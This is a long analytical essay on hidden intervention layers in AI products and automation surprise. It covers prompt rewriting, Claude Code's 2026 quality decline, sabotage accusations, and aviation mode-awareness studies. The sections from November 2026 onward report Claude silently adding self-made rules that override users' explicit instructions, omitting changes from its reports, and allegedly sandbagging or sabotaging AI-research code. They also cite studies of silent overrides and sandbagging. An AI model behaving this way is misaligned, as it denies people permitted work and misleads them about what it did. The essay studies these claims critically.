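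People learn more accurately what a system will do when its refusals are visible. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, within a few encounters, undergraduates knew when a refusal was likely and roughly how ChatGPT would word it. One student asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a job in a student residence, as if the chatbot were the applicant, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline. Visible refusals have a drawback, because other students gave up after one, but those students knew what had happened.

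An experiment on image generators shows how much people gain by adapting their prompts and how hidden rewriting can reduce the benefit of a better model. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues recruited 2,059 people online in December 2023 and analysed the results of 1,893. Each participant had 25 minutes to reproduce one of 15 target pictures by writing prompts, with at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was among the closest fifth.

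The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with its default rewriting by GPT-4, or to DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone. Participants didn't know which system they had or that it might rewrite their prompts. To measure success, the researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt and used a neural network to score how closely each picture resembled the target.

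When instructed not to rewrite prompts, DALL-E 3 raised the average similarity score by 0.0164 over DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. Its users also wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer. To measure how much the change in prompts mattered, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. The better model accounted for about half of the gain, and the changes in people's prompts accounted for the rest.

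With GPT-4 rewriting prompts by default, DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 was only 0.0069, so rewriting had removed 58 per cent of the benefit (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 76 per cent). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added details irrelevant to the photograph the person was trying to match, or had subtly changed the prompt's meaning.

The experiment can't show how much of the 58 per cent was due to false lessons, because rewriting could have spoiled the pictures directly, even for a participant who had learned nothing false. The researchers could have separated the two effects by running this group's original prompts through the system that was told not to rewrite, but they re-ran only the other groups' prompts. They also didn't tell any group about the rewriting, so the result measures the loss from hidden rewriting in one task but doesn't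 show how much of that loss disclosure would have prevented.

A smaller finding shows that people can quickly correct a false belief when they know enough about the system. The researchers had told everyone that each prompt would stand alone, but many second prompts referred back to the first, and the scores dipped. By the third attempt, most people had stopped doing this and the scores recovered. Participants already knew the rule that explained the bad result, but nothing they knew could have explained a detail that GPT-4 had added.

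When people lack such a rule, they make one up. Eslami and colleagues mention earlier research on teenagers who added product names to their Facebook posts because they believed the algorithm favoured commercial words. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, a later paper from the same Facebook research, recorded ten "folk theories" that participants held about how the feed worked. Some of these theories may be right, but a user who acts on one gets little feedback about whether it worked.

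### Tests of a different system

Developers can test a system more carefully than most users do, but a test measures only the mix of hidden states present at the time. Suppose the cleaning shop's developer tries 1,000 questions before launch, none of which triggers a layer, and 10 per cent of the answers are poor. The usual margin of error is about two percentage points either way. If customers' questions later cause a layer to alter 30 per cent of requests, 31 per cent of the answers will be poor. Testing 10,000 such questions before launch would have narrowed the margin of error around the 10 per cent estimate without revealing the higher rate.

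People can also make the opposite mistake. A company that evaluates a model mainly on security questions may constantly trigger the model's classifiers, then reject it even though it would have suited most of the staff. Timing also matters, as with the developer in Bogotá whose assistant got the date wrong only in the evening.

Moving between products is another source of error. O'Brien and colleagues point out that tools with similar interfaces can have very different capabilities. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to run Python in 2023, only some paying users had it at first, and they had to switch it on. Someone who tested a prompt with it on and then gave the prompt to a colleague with a free account was in effect sharing a prompt tested on a different system.

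The researchers in the image experiment faced this problem themselves. Their hidden instruction told GPT-4 to use each prompt as written, but GPT-4 still changed 59 per cent of the prompts, though less drastically than in the group with default rewriting. The estimated loss of 58 per cent therefore comes from comparing heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting, and it might have been larger if the prompts had reached DALL-E 3 unchanged. The researchers knew the instruction had often failed because OpenAI's API returned the altered text. Without that text, they might have described their comparison group as free of rewriting.

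OpenAI also changed its content filters after the experiment and before the researchers generated more pictures. In these later runs, about 2 per cent of the prompts produced fewer pictures than requested, or none. To keep such changes from distorting the main comparison, Jahani and colleagues regenerated the pictures for both models over the same period. This made the comparison fair, but they couldn't use it to predict how either system would behave after the next change.

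### Comparing people who know with people who don't

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the closest thing to a randomised test of disclosure in a chatbot, compared people who talked to a manipulative chatbot with others who also saw disclosures of its tactics during the conversation. The disclosures significantly reduced how far the chatbot shifted people's beliefs. They also lowered trust in its intentions, from an average rating of 5.02 to 3.51, which seems appropriate because it was trying to manipulate them. These results don't establish whether people became better at predicting what the chatbot would do. Most intervention layers aren't meant to manipulate people, so a warning about one might lower trust more than it should.

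The Facebook study offers some evidence on that worry. Many participants were angry at first, but by the end of the session 21 of the 40 appreciated the filter, often because the hidden posts turned out to be dull. Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up message. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and most reported that they now used Facebook differently, for example by sorting posts by date. Six were less satisfied, and one had stopped using the site because Facebook's failure to mention the filter had felt like a lie. Unhappy participants may have been less likely to reply, and nobody checked whether those who stayed could predict the feed any better.

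A direct test of nondisclosure would have all participants use a system with the same layer, tell only some of them when the layer acted, and then ask them all to predict how the system would respond to new requests. The image experiment nearly had the materials for such a test, because the researchers recorded each rewritten prompt that the API returned, but they didn't show those prompts to any participants.

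## Why did developers suspect sabotage months after the hidden limit was withdrawn?

Anthropic withdrew the hidden limit on Fable 5 in June 2026, but in late November developers accused its models of sabotaging machine-learning work. Their distrust predated Fable 5. In March and April, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suspected the company of secretly making it worse. Anthropic denied this, then acknowledged that its changes to the product had lowered the quality of Claude's work.

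### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed the records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. According to TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount*, Laurenzo argued that the model was reasoning less deeply than before, stopping too early and backtracking more often. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered "This is false" to claims of secret degradation. Cherny said that one new setting only hid the model's reasoning from the display, and that Claude now worked at medium effort by default, which users could raise with a command.

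One benchmark result that circulated with the complaints was weaker evidence than it looked. BridgeBench, a testing platform, reported that Claude's accuracy had dropped from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent, which took it from second place to tenth. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the two runs covered different sets of tasks, and that scores on directly comparable tasks had changed only modestly. If a model solves 90 per cent of easy tasks and 50 per cent of hard ones, the same model will score 80 per cent when three-quarters of the tasks are easy and 60 per cent when three-quarters are hard.

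On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In force | What Anthropic told users at the time | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | A message in the product explained why, and later notices made the setting clearer | Users found Claude less intelligent |
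| Older reasoning deleted once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | No notice mentioned in Anthropic's account | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made its choices |
| System prompt capped text between tool calls at 25 words, and most final answers at 100 | 16 to 20 April | No notice mentioned in Anthropic's account | One evaluation later showed a 3 per cent drop |

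All three changes were intervention layers. They didn't change the model's weights or affect developers who used the API directly, and Willison (2026) wrote that the models themselves were not to blame. Users were therefore right that Claude Code had got worse. By Anthropic's account, Cherny was also right that nobody had secretly degraded the model, but his answer did little to help anyone whose agent kept forgetting what it was doing.

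The timing made the decline hard to recognise. The first two changes overlapped for twelve days, and from 10 to 16 April none of the three was active, so two users could disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the faults, partly because an unrelated change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Once the company was investigating the bug, it took more than a week to confirm the cause.

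Many customers didn't believe this was the whole story. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It then attributed the trouble to changes meant to reduce delays and token use, which it said it had announced in its public changelog. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and many suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but said it never intentionally degrades its models. The published account doesn't settle that dispute, because a lower effort setting saves computing power no matter why the company chose it.

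### The accusations of November 2026

On 24 November, Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur who had once done contract work for Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models used for AI research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". He released a set of instructions for coding agents, called DoNotSabotage, that sends such work to models from OpenAI and Google. As evidence, he said that Claude would admit to "a mistake" without explaining it (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*).

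Two days later a developer known as Astropulse, who works on AI-generated pixel art, posted a comparison that drew 1.2 million views. A picture model built with Claude's help looked worse after 24,000 training steps than one built with Google's Gemini Neon after only 4,000. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), listed three faults that an audit had found in Claude's code:

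- Claude had frozen the text conditioning, the part of the system that makes pictures match their captions, despite an instruction not to.
- It hadn't stored the numerical form of each caption as instructed, so the program recalculated it at every step.
- It ran gradient accumulation, which combines several small batches of data before each adjustment to the model, four to six times per step, and this slowed training.

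Gemini also audited Astropulse's other projects and, according to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), reported "active decisions" to slow down the developer's tools.

Jake Kozloski, founder of the dating company Keeper AI, wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had intentionally sabotaged a model for estimating people's IQ. A timestamped record he posted appeared to show Claude agreeing to add a racial preference, then removing it under a rule it had made itself, without reporting the removal.

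Edwin Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, replied to Schirano on 25 November that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". In a longer post two days later, Arbus said that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". Arbus said the company had also seen this in its own work and in models without any training limit on AI research, including Claude Opus 5.5. Users could ask Claude to review its rules and delete them.

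### The limit that Anthropic announced

Arbus mentioned a training limit because Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, did have one. According to the launch post, quoted in Breunig's *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026), Anthropic took steps during training to limit the model's progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Two examples are writing faster kernels (low-level code for AI chips) and improving the architecture of large language models. In such areas, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5.

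The post also said that Anthropic does not alter these skills while the model serves users, and that a few topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, trigger a visible fallback to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had therefore disclosed both the limit and the fallback. Outsiders can also measure a limit made in training. Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on benchmarks of AI development.

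The limit was also mild. In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated that model's AI research ability at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1, a version of its strongest model from earlier in the year. A model held to that level should still be able to store a caption's numbers instead of recalculating them. Anthropic said the limit had not affected "traditional" machine-learning research, but that boundary is vague, and a developer modifying a small language model could reasonably wonder whether their work counts as traditional.

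### Why an apology proves little

Schirano's evidence included Claude's admission of a mistake. Breunig argues that such admissions are worthless because a model challenged after a long and disappointing session "will almost always apologize", even if it made a good choice. Breunig suggests testing this by pretending to be angry about work that went well.

An admission is evidence of sabotage only if a model admits fault more often when it has done something wrong than when it hasn't. If it admits fault 75 per cent of the time in both cases, an admission shouldn't change a user's opinion. It may still be a useful lead. Breunig thinks asking a model why it did something can bring up a forgotten instruction from hundreds of lines earlier, which the user can then look for in the record.

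### Telling Claude what its code is for

Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran a controlled test within days of the accusations. For *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), Du gave Claude Code the same tasks but varied what it was told about their purpose. Some sessions included only the task. In others, Du told the agent that its code would become training data for a new model, or added that no human would review it. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) reports that the model tested was Opus 5.5.

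In the main task, Claude had to write a faster kernel for part of a neural network. A session counted as a success only if the kernel compiled, gave correct results on new inputs and ran faster than the standard version. At first Du found that the success rate fell from 92 per cent for the plain task to 69 per cent when Claude was told that its code was unreviewed training data, a relative drop of 25 per cent.

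Critics then noticed that each session had a 20-minute limit. Sessions with the fuller description took 42 per cent longer, so one that would have finished in 15 minutes might need just over 21 and score zero, however good its code. When Du repeated the test on 36 other network designs, the gap shrank to 7 per cent. らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as a 25 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise. That range includes no effect, but it also reaches the original result.

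*Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026), a later and more informative version of the study, reports 855 sessions and adds a fourth description, in which a named engineer would review every line. With a limit of 60 minutes, about nine in ten kernels succeeded under every description. When Claude was told that nobody would review the code, it took 25 per cent longer and used 22 per cent more turns. In all 162 sessions of the second task, Claude repaired a fault that Du had planted in a script for training nanoGPT, a small language model.

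Du concluded that this did not look like sandbagging, because the agent did more work rather than less. That reasoning is fair for sandbagging, but it doesn't rule out sabotage, since a saboteur might also work hard. The success rates are better evidence, because Du measured them by running the code and ignored Claude's own reports.

The experiment's design leaves two of the developers' suspicions untested. Even the plain task involved kernels or training a language model, so a hidden layer triggered by the subject would have affected every group equally, and comparing the groups wouldn't have revealed it. Opus 5.5 also didn't have Fable 5.2's training limit, so the experiment couldn't test that limit's effects. The results are evidence against a narrower idea, that Claude does worse work once it learns that its code will help to train another model.

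### Changed instructions in office work

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) found a much larger effect in ordinary business tasks. The study gave 145 prompts from 12 business areas to 15 models, for 2,175 tests in total. Each prompt was a clear, lawful instruction, such as to draft payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. A model could follow the instruction or suggest changes separately from the draft. AlShikh counted a silent override when the model weakened or altered the instruction without saying so.

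| Model | Silent overrides | Share of 145 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 | 12.4% |
| All 13 non-Claude models, average | 8.4 | 5.8% |

These percentages count incomplete tests as cases where the model followed its instructions. Excluding them raises the figures to 46.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35.8 per cent for Fable 5.2, which implies about 134 and 120 usable results. The ranking stays the same, and the gap between Claude and the other models is far too wide to be chance.

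The importance of the gap depends on what counts as an override. If a manager asks for payment within 90 days and the model writes 60, it has clearly overridden the instruction. If it keeps the 90 days but adds "unless the law requires otherwise", readers may disagree about whether it weakened the instruction or drafted it competently. A strict rule would count more overrides for a model that often adds qualifications. The two Claude models overrode 70.8 per cent of the legal prompts, but legal prompts also produced the other models' highest rate among the areas AlShikh singled out, 19.9 per cent. Each area had only about a dozen prompts, so the figures for single areas are rough.

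AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides, over four turns each. Claude admitted in 75.4 per cent of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. Breunig's objection applies to this result, because AlShikh had already classed all of these drafts as overrides. To find out whether the admissions are reliable, someone would have to make the same accusation about drafts that followed the instructions.

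In the study, Opus 5.5, which did not have the training limit, overrode more instructions than Fable 5.2, and it did so in fields such as law and human resources that have nothing to do with building AI. Something other than the limit must therefore be making Claude silently change instructions. But the study tested the models through the companies' APIs, so the results can't show whether the cause is a habit learned in training or an instruction added on Anthropic's servers.

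### Which explanation fits which complaint

Kozloski's record fits overcaution best. The dispute concerned race and IQ rather than frontier AI, so neither the training limit nor a revived version of June's hidden limit would explain it. Breunig expects Claude to fall back on its training when a task raises questions of privacy, copyright or regulation, and a racial filter is a similar case. The word "overcaution" suggests a malfunction, although some people would want a model to object to such a filter. Kozloski's complaint about the silence was stronger because, like June's hidden limit, it gave the customer nothing to dispute.

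A related explanation is that models make changes nobody asked for, even when they don't object to the work. Breunig found that a passing remark during experiments with Claude could lead it to change many variables in the next run without mentioning it. GPT and GLM models did the same, as did models with their safety training removed. Telling the models to fix all variables and change one at a time largely solved the problem. This is one person's experience, but a restriction built by Anthropic wouldn't explain the same behaviour in its competitors' models.

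Astropulse's three faults could easily be ordinary mistakes. Storing the captions' numbers makes sense only if the component that produces them stays fixed, because otherwise they go out of date. Astropulse also told Claude not to freeze the text conditioning. The two instructions are compatible if the second refers to a different component, but an agent could confuse the components. Recalculating the numbers slows training but doesn't make the pictures worse, so of the three faults, the frozen component is the most likely cause of the poor pictures.

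Astropulse's comparison also had only one project on each side, and coding agents' results vary a good deal from run to run. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports that rerunning an unchanged setup on 45 hard programming tasks reversed the outcome on a median of 13 per cent of them. A success with Gemini after a failure with Claude is therefore weak evidence about either model. Gemini's reference to "active decisions" is a guess about intent based on finished code.

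A hidden layer could produce the same faults, so it remains possible in Astropulse's case and in Schirano's. There is some evidence against a layer that impairs all AI research. When the company Prime Intellect had models look for ways to train nanoGPT in fewer steps, Fable 5 came first, closing 81.7 per cent of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Its best result took 8.7 days of work, far longer than the hidden limit had lasted, so Anthropic wasn't crippling all of the model's AI research after June. But that result concerns an older model, and a layer could affect only some requests.

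No one can match Schirano's general accusation to any of these causes without a record of what Claude was asked and what it did. As of 27 November, Breunig had not seen anyone publish full records or a repeatable experiment. Zafar recommends that tools for checking an agent's work keep "not established" as a separate verdict from "confirmed" and "refuted", and "not established" is the right verdict on deliberate sabotage here.

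### Why Anthropic's denial didn't settle the matter

Users already suspected secret degradation in March, three months before Fable 5 came out, so June's hidden limit can't have started the distrust, but it did make the suspicion more specific. In the spring, people had to guess at a motive and a method, but by November they could point to the outdated system card, in which Anthropic had named both. Screenshots of it circulated alongside the new complaints. When a training run was slow, a developer who remembered June could suspect a hidden limit as well as the model or the prompt.

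Anthropic's denial also needed several qualifications. Arbus had to explain that the company was not weakening answers about AI research as it served them, that it had done so for two days in June, and that it had limited some of the same skills in training. Fable 5.2 also passed questions on a few topics to an older model. These statements are consistent, but readers must distinguish between several kinds of restriction, any of which can lead to a disappointing kernel, and must take the denial itself on trust.

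The suspicion harmed developers even if every complaint came from an ordinary mistake. Those who installed Schirano's tool sent their research to other companies' models, in which Breunig had seen the same unannounced changes. Developers who blamed sabotage also had less reason to try the instruction that had largely fixed the problem for Breunig.

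## What has research on automation surprise found?

The researcher Earl Wiener studied glass cockpits, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. He reported that airline pilots in the 1980s most often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next. Developers asked much the same questions about Claude in 2026. These questions arise when a machine does something that its operator didn't expect and can't readily explain, which researchers came to call an automation surprise.

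### Surprises with the flight management system

A flight management system is a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. Pilots type the route, speeds and altitudes into a keyboard unit, or dial a single target, such as a new heading, into a separate panel. The system has many modes, each with its own way of controlling the aircraft, and abbreviations on a screen show which are active. It has at least five ways to change altitude. Some mode changes follow a pilot's command, but others happen when the aircraft reaches a target or nears an unsafe speed.

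Wiener found that about 55 per cent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft were still surprised by its automation, and about 20 per cent didn't understand all of its modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, then set out to learn what the surprises were. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. These pilots averaged 944 hours on the aircraft.

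Many reports concerned vertical navigation, the function that calculates when and how steeply to descend. In one, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but the pilots hadn't changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft reached the displayed starting point for its descent but stayed level while its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent, the computer commanded 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, and the speed rose to the maximum.

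Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded. For instance, if pilots set too steep a climb, the system could switch to a mode that protected the aircraft's speed, which might dramatically change the rate of climb.

The airline also ran three slightly different versions of the software, which contributed to 54 reports of rejected entries. The versions required different formats for the same instruction, and the message "Invalid Entry" didn't help pilots find the right one. A pilot who had learned one version correctly therefore had the wrong idea of how another worked. Developers are in a similar position when a provider changes a model but keeps its name.

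Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and pilots with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply. A questionnaire also can't uncover gaps that pilots don't know they have. Sarter and Woods therefore watched ten crews train for the 737-300, and then designed an experiment around the situations that had caused trouble.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of 1,011 hours flying glass cockpits in service, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each participant did. The researchers also asked questions at quiet moments.

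Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

| Task | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 16 of 20 left out this step |
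| Leave the automatic approach mode to avoid traffic | Three methods work, but pressing the approach button again doesn't | 3 knew all three methods, and 7 knew none |
| Predict the throttle's mode labels during takeoff | Two labels appear, one after the other | 5 predicted both |
| Say when the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, becomes available | It does so below 2,000 feet | 5 knew the altitude |

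In another test, the simulator cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The signal's indicator disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, yet some took several minutes to notice. The researchers didn't measure the delays precisely, but they reasonably concluded that removing an indicator is a poor way to alert someone to a problem.

The experienced pilots did markedly better than the trainees on only three tasks. On one of these, nine of the fourteen experienced pilots knew what the system would do if they asked for too steep a climb, while none of the six trainees did. Sarter and Woods argue that ordinary flights seldom expose the other gaps in pilots' knowledge, because unusual situations are rare and pilots can get by with a few familiar methods. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards.

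The researchers took this as a sign that pilots overestimate their understanding. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared these results with other pilots' survey answers rather than asking the twenty to rate themselves beforehand. They also asked the pilots to describe how they would abandon the takeoff, and a pilot who forgot to mention the automatic throttle might still react when they felt the levers move.

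The takeoff question also showed that people can know a fact and fail to use it, which psychologists call inert knowledge. Three of the sixteen pilots who left out the throttle realised their mistake as soon as the researchers mentioned it. Similarly, a developer who has read in a launch announcement that a provider sometimes switches models may not think of it when a session goes wrong.

### When the same action has a different effect

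Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. A mistake therefore required an action, such as typing a command that meant something else in the current mode. Sarter and Woods point out that a modern cockpit can change mode while the pilot does nothing, so a pilot can also make a mistake by failing to step in. Pilots need to keep track of the current mode and anticipate the next one, which Sarter and Woods call mode awareness.

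Sarter and Woods illustrate this with an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. It had entered a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the chosen speed by pitching the aircraft down. One of the three ways to activate this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off, within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot apparently did this without expecting the mode to change, and the crew discovered the problem only ten seconds before impact.

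Selecting a lower altitude was an ordinary action, but its effect depended on a state the pilot wasn't tracking. The developer in Bogotá had a much less dangerous version of this problem when attaching a search tool changed the model's answer to a question about the day of the week.

### The conditions for a surprise

Automation surprises are most likely when a machine acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its operator's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Woods and Sarter set out this account in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), having developed it with Charles Billings in a 1997 chapter.

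These conditions reinforce one another. An operator with a complete mental model could predict a change that the display barely showed, and clear feedback could alert an operator who hadn't predicted it. Weak feedback also keeps mental models incomplete, because people can't learn from changes they never notice.

According to Woods and Sarter, crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the displays. For example, the aircraft may fly through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then, the crew may have too little time to recover. Most surprises have no serious consequences because pilots correct them. This protects passengers but also hides the design problem, since there is no accident to investigate.

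The switch to GPT-5.2 in Codex meets all three conditions, because it happened without an instruction, the subscriber didn't know the rule behind it, and the log didn't include a reason. The subscriber noticed the slowness first, as a pilot might notice a change in the aircraft's speed before checking the mode.

Woods and Sarter also recorded how designers responded to evidence of such problems. Some said the system had "performed as designed", and others blamed erratic human behaviour. These are paraphrases from conversations, so they don't show how common either response was. A system can work as designed and still surprise its operator, so a provider's assurance that nothing is broken may not answer a user's complaint. When users complained about Claude Code in the spring of 2026, part of the trouble came from changes Anthropic had made on purpose.

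### Norman's case for better feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, a 1989 report, the psychologist Donald Norman argued that poor feedback was the main cause of such problems. Many people in the 1980s blamed too much automation instead. The Royal Society published a version of the report as a paper in 1990.

One of his cases is a crew's account of a fuel leak in 1987. As one wing lost fuel, the aircraft became unbalanced, and the autopilot compensated by gradually turning the control wheel. The crew didn't notice this at first. The second officer told the captain about a puzzling fuel reading, and the captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. The captain then saw that the wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll.

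Norman asks readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automatic in both cases. But a first officer who had to keep correcting the balance would probably have said so, and the crew would have started looking for the cause much earlier.

Norman uses a 1979 crash on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, which didn't involve an autopilot, to show that the problem can occur without automation. The first officer warned that the approach was too low, but the captain was incapacitated and didn't reply. The captain rarely answered such calls anyway, so his silence didn't seem unusual. The case supports Norman's point that silence is dangerous in itself, although the junior first officer was also reluctant to challenge the captain, who was president of the airline.

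Norman also explains why designers leave feedback out. A control device can work without giving anyone feedback, so its design seems finished once it works. People need the feedback only when something unexpected happens. The same reasoning applies to a router, which can successfully send a message to another model whether or not the user knows.

Norman accepts that the fuel-leak crew had feedback, because the wheel was moving in front of them, but he argues that information has to attract attention to be useful. He took part in an informal re-enactment of the leak in a NASA simulator, in which the second officer missed the position of the wheel despite having read the accident report. More alarms wouldn't necessarily help, since Norman thought cockpits already had too many unreliable ones.

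He wanted machines to comment on their work as a good colleague would, but acknowledged that nobody knew how to build one that did this well. He hadn't yet formally tested his thought experiments, so they make his explanation plausible but don't measure how much this commentary would help. A language model can now hold a conversation that a 1980s autopilot could not, but it may have no information about the router or filter that acted on the request. Its fluency therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the hidden layer also reports what it has done.

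### A formal test, worked on a chatbot

Michael Heymann, a computer scientist, and Asaf Degani of NASA looked for a way to find such problems in a design before anyone uses it. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, they analyse what information an interface provides rather than how it looks. They count manuals and training as part of what the user has to work with.

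One formal test compares two diagrams. The first shows the machine's states, with an arrow for each event that moves it from one state to another. The second shows the user's mental model in the same form, based only on what the user can see or has learned. An analyst starts both diagrams together, applies the same events to each, and lists every pair of states they reach. The design fails if the machine responds differently to the same action in two states that look the same to the user, and the difference affects the user's task.

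An imaginary chatbot starts every conversation with a strong model. If a classifier flags a message, the chatbot switches to a weak model until the user starts a new conversation. Both models answer easy questions well, but only the strong one can answer hard questions. For simplicity, this example assumes that each model behaves the same way every time.

If the provider gives no notice, the user's diagram has a single state, "the model I chose", in which hard questions get good answers. The machine's diagram has two states. At the start of a conversation, the machine is in the first state, with the strong model active, and the user's prediction is correct. After a flagged message, the machine moves to the second state, but the user still expects good answers to hard questions.

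| Design | Model actually active | Model the user believes is active | Answer the user expects to a hard question | Answer the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | Strong | Strong | Good | Good |
| No notice | Weak | Strong | Good | Poor |
| Lasting notice | Strong | Strong | Good | Good |
| Lasting notice | Weak | Weak | Poor | Poor |

The second row fails the test because no single expectation is correct in both states. If the user decided that the chatbot is bad at hard questions, that prediction would be wrong whenever the strong model was active.

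A general announcement that the provider sometimes switches models isn't enough either. It adds a second state to the user's diagram, but the user can't see the event that leads to it. After any message that a classifier might have flagged, the user has to allow for the possibility that either model is responding. Publishing the classifier's policy would narrow the uncertainty, but the user still couldn't know how the classifier had scored a particular message.

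If a notice stays on the screen while the weak model is active, the user's diagram changes whenever the machine does, and the design passes. The user can then predict what will happen to the next hard question, even if they dislike the weak model or don't know that opening a new conversation brings back the strong one.

The result depends on how the switching works. In September 2025, ChatGPT's router judged each message separately, so users couldn't tell from a label on one reply which model would answer the next. Such a label explains the reply it appears on and may help people learn which subjects cause a switch.

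Under the test, a hidden difference matters only when it changes the result of something the user is trying to do, so a provider doesn't have to reveal everything. If two servers run identical models, the user can safely treat them as one state. Someone who asks only easy questions can also treat the strong and weak models as one state.

A design can pass the test and still fail in use, because the test assumes that the user notices and remembers every signal. The simulator display showed the loss of the landing signal, but some of the pilots did not notice it for minutes.

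### How often pilots are surprised

Laboratory studies create difficult situations, so they can't show how often surprises occur in ordinary work. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights.

Fewer than one in ten of the automation surprises that De Boer and Hurts studied put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude, and only one led to damage. They estimated that a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex flight modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours. The researchers concluded that complex systems and interfaces caused the surprises,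 rather than errors in pilots' thinking.

De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the same survey in a second paper, *Models of Automation Surprise*, to compare two explanations. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey emphasise complacency, where people trust a reliable machine too much and stop checking it. Amy Rankin and colleagues emphasise sense-making. On their view, pilots constantly fit what they see to their current understanding of the situation, and are surprised when the mismatch grows too large to ignore. Lack of knowledge about the system supports the sense-making explanation, because people with a poor mental model have more trouble interpreting what they see.

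De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each explanation and found that the answers fitted sense-making better every time, but their evidence is weaker than this result suggests.

The researchers reasoned that if complacency caused automation surprises, a surprise should sharply reduce a pilot's trust. But 106 of 180 pilots reported no change in trust, and only 17 reported a reduction in the upper half of the scale. This is the best of the three results, although under the complacency theory one failure may, but need not, reduce trust considerably.

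They also expected complacent pilots to need an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem, but 89 per cent said they had noticed it themselves. However, the survey had asked pilots to recall the last time they exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and people who exclaim this have usually noticed something already. Pilots too complacent to notice a mode change had nothing to report.

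The third comparison was about causes, and pilots could choose more than one. They blamed a system malfunction in 63 per cent of the cases. De Boer and Dekker interpreted this as a lack of understanding, reasoning that aircraft systems rarely malfunction. That is plausible, but nobody checked the individual cases, and by interpreting the most common answer this way, they counted it as support for one side.

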